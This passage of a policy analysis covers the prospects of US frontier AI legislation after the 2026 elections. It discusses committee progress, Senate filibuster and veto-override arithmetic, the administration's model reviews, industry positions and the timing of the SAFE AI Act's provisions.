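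A company does not need the European Commission's permission to release a model. So far, there appears to be no public record of a fine under California's law or of a European order to withdraw a frontier model. That is weak evidence about either law, because California's is less than a year old and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### What a bill would need to become law

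Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the House schedule until January, has described a "light touch" approach to AI. Trahan and Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who co-wrote SAFE AI, led a bipartisan appeal for faster action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement on what to do.

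Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the committees and the schedule in both chambers. Trahan sits on House Energy and Commerce, the committee most likely to handle a frontier bill, and Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce. Committee approval should therefore be much easier to get than in 2026.

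A bill would be harder to pass in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. With 54 seats, Democrats would need at least six Republicans. Hawley is an obvious candidate, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill-switch bill of his own in September, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other Republicans may ask for preemption in return for their votes, which would lose some of the Democrats and safety groups that now support a bill.

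President Trump would then have to sign it. If he vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives, so about 13 Republican senators and up to 39 House Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Few Republicans are likely to defy him on this unless another serious incident happens first.

Trump responded to the election results by promising vetoes, but a veto isn't certain. His 2026 order ruled out mandatory licensing, yet his administration has since moved towards something close to it. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts in July about whether the administration's reviews were truly voluntary. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire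 outside safety auditors. They think MONITOR would largely write the administration's current approach into law. Trump might accept a statute that confirmed those powers, but he has less reason to sign one that made officials publish their standards and defend their decisions at a hearing.

The companies have moved closer to accepting some federal control, though only in forms they favor. Altman lobbied against requiring government approval for releases in June, but at the end of November he and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Anthropic wants the federal government to have the power to block models, but only under strict conditions. The companies' support could win over Republicans who worry about harming the industry, but each company will probably prefer rules it could already meet.

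Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly and Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would not begin until 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. Congress could instead pass the emergency power and incident reporting first, perhaps as part of the annual defence act, and leave release approval for later.
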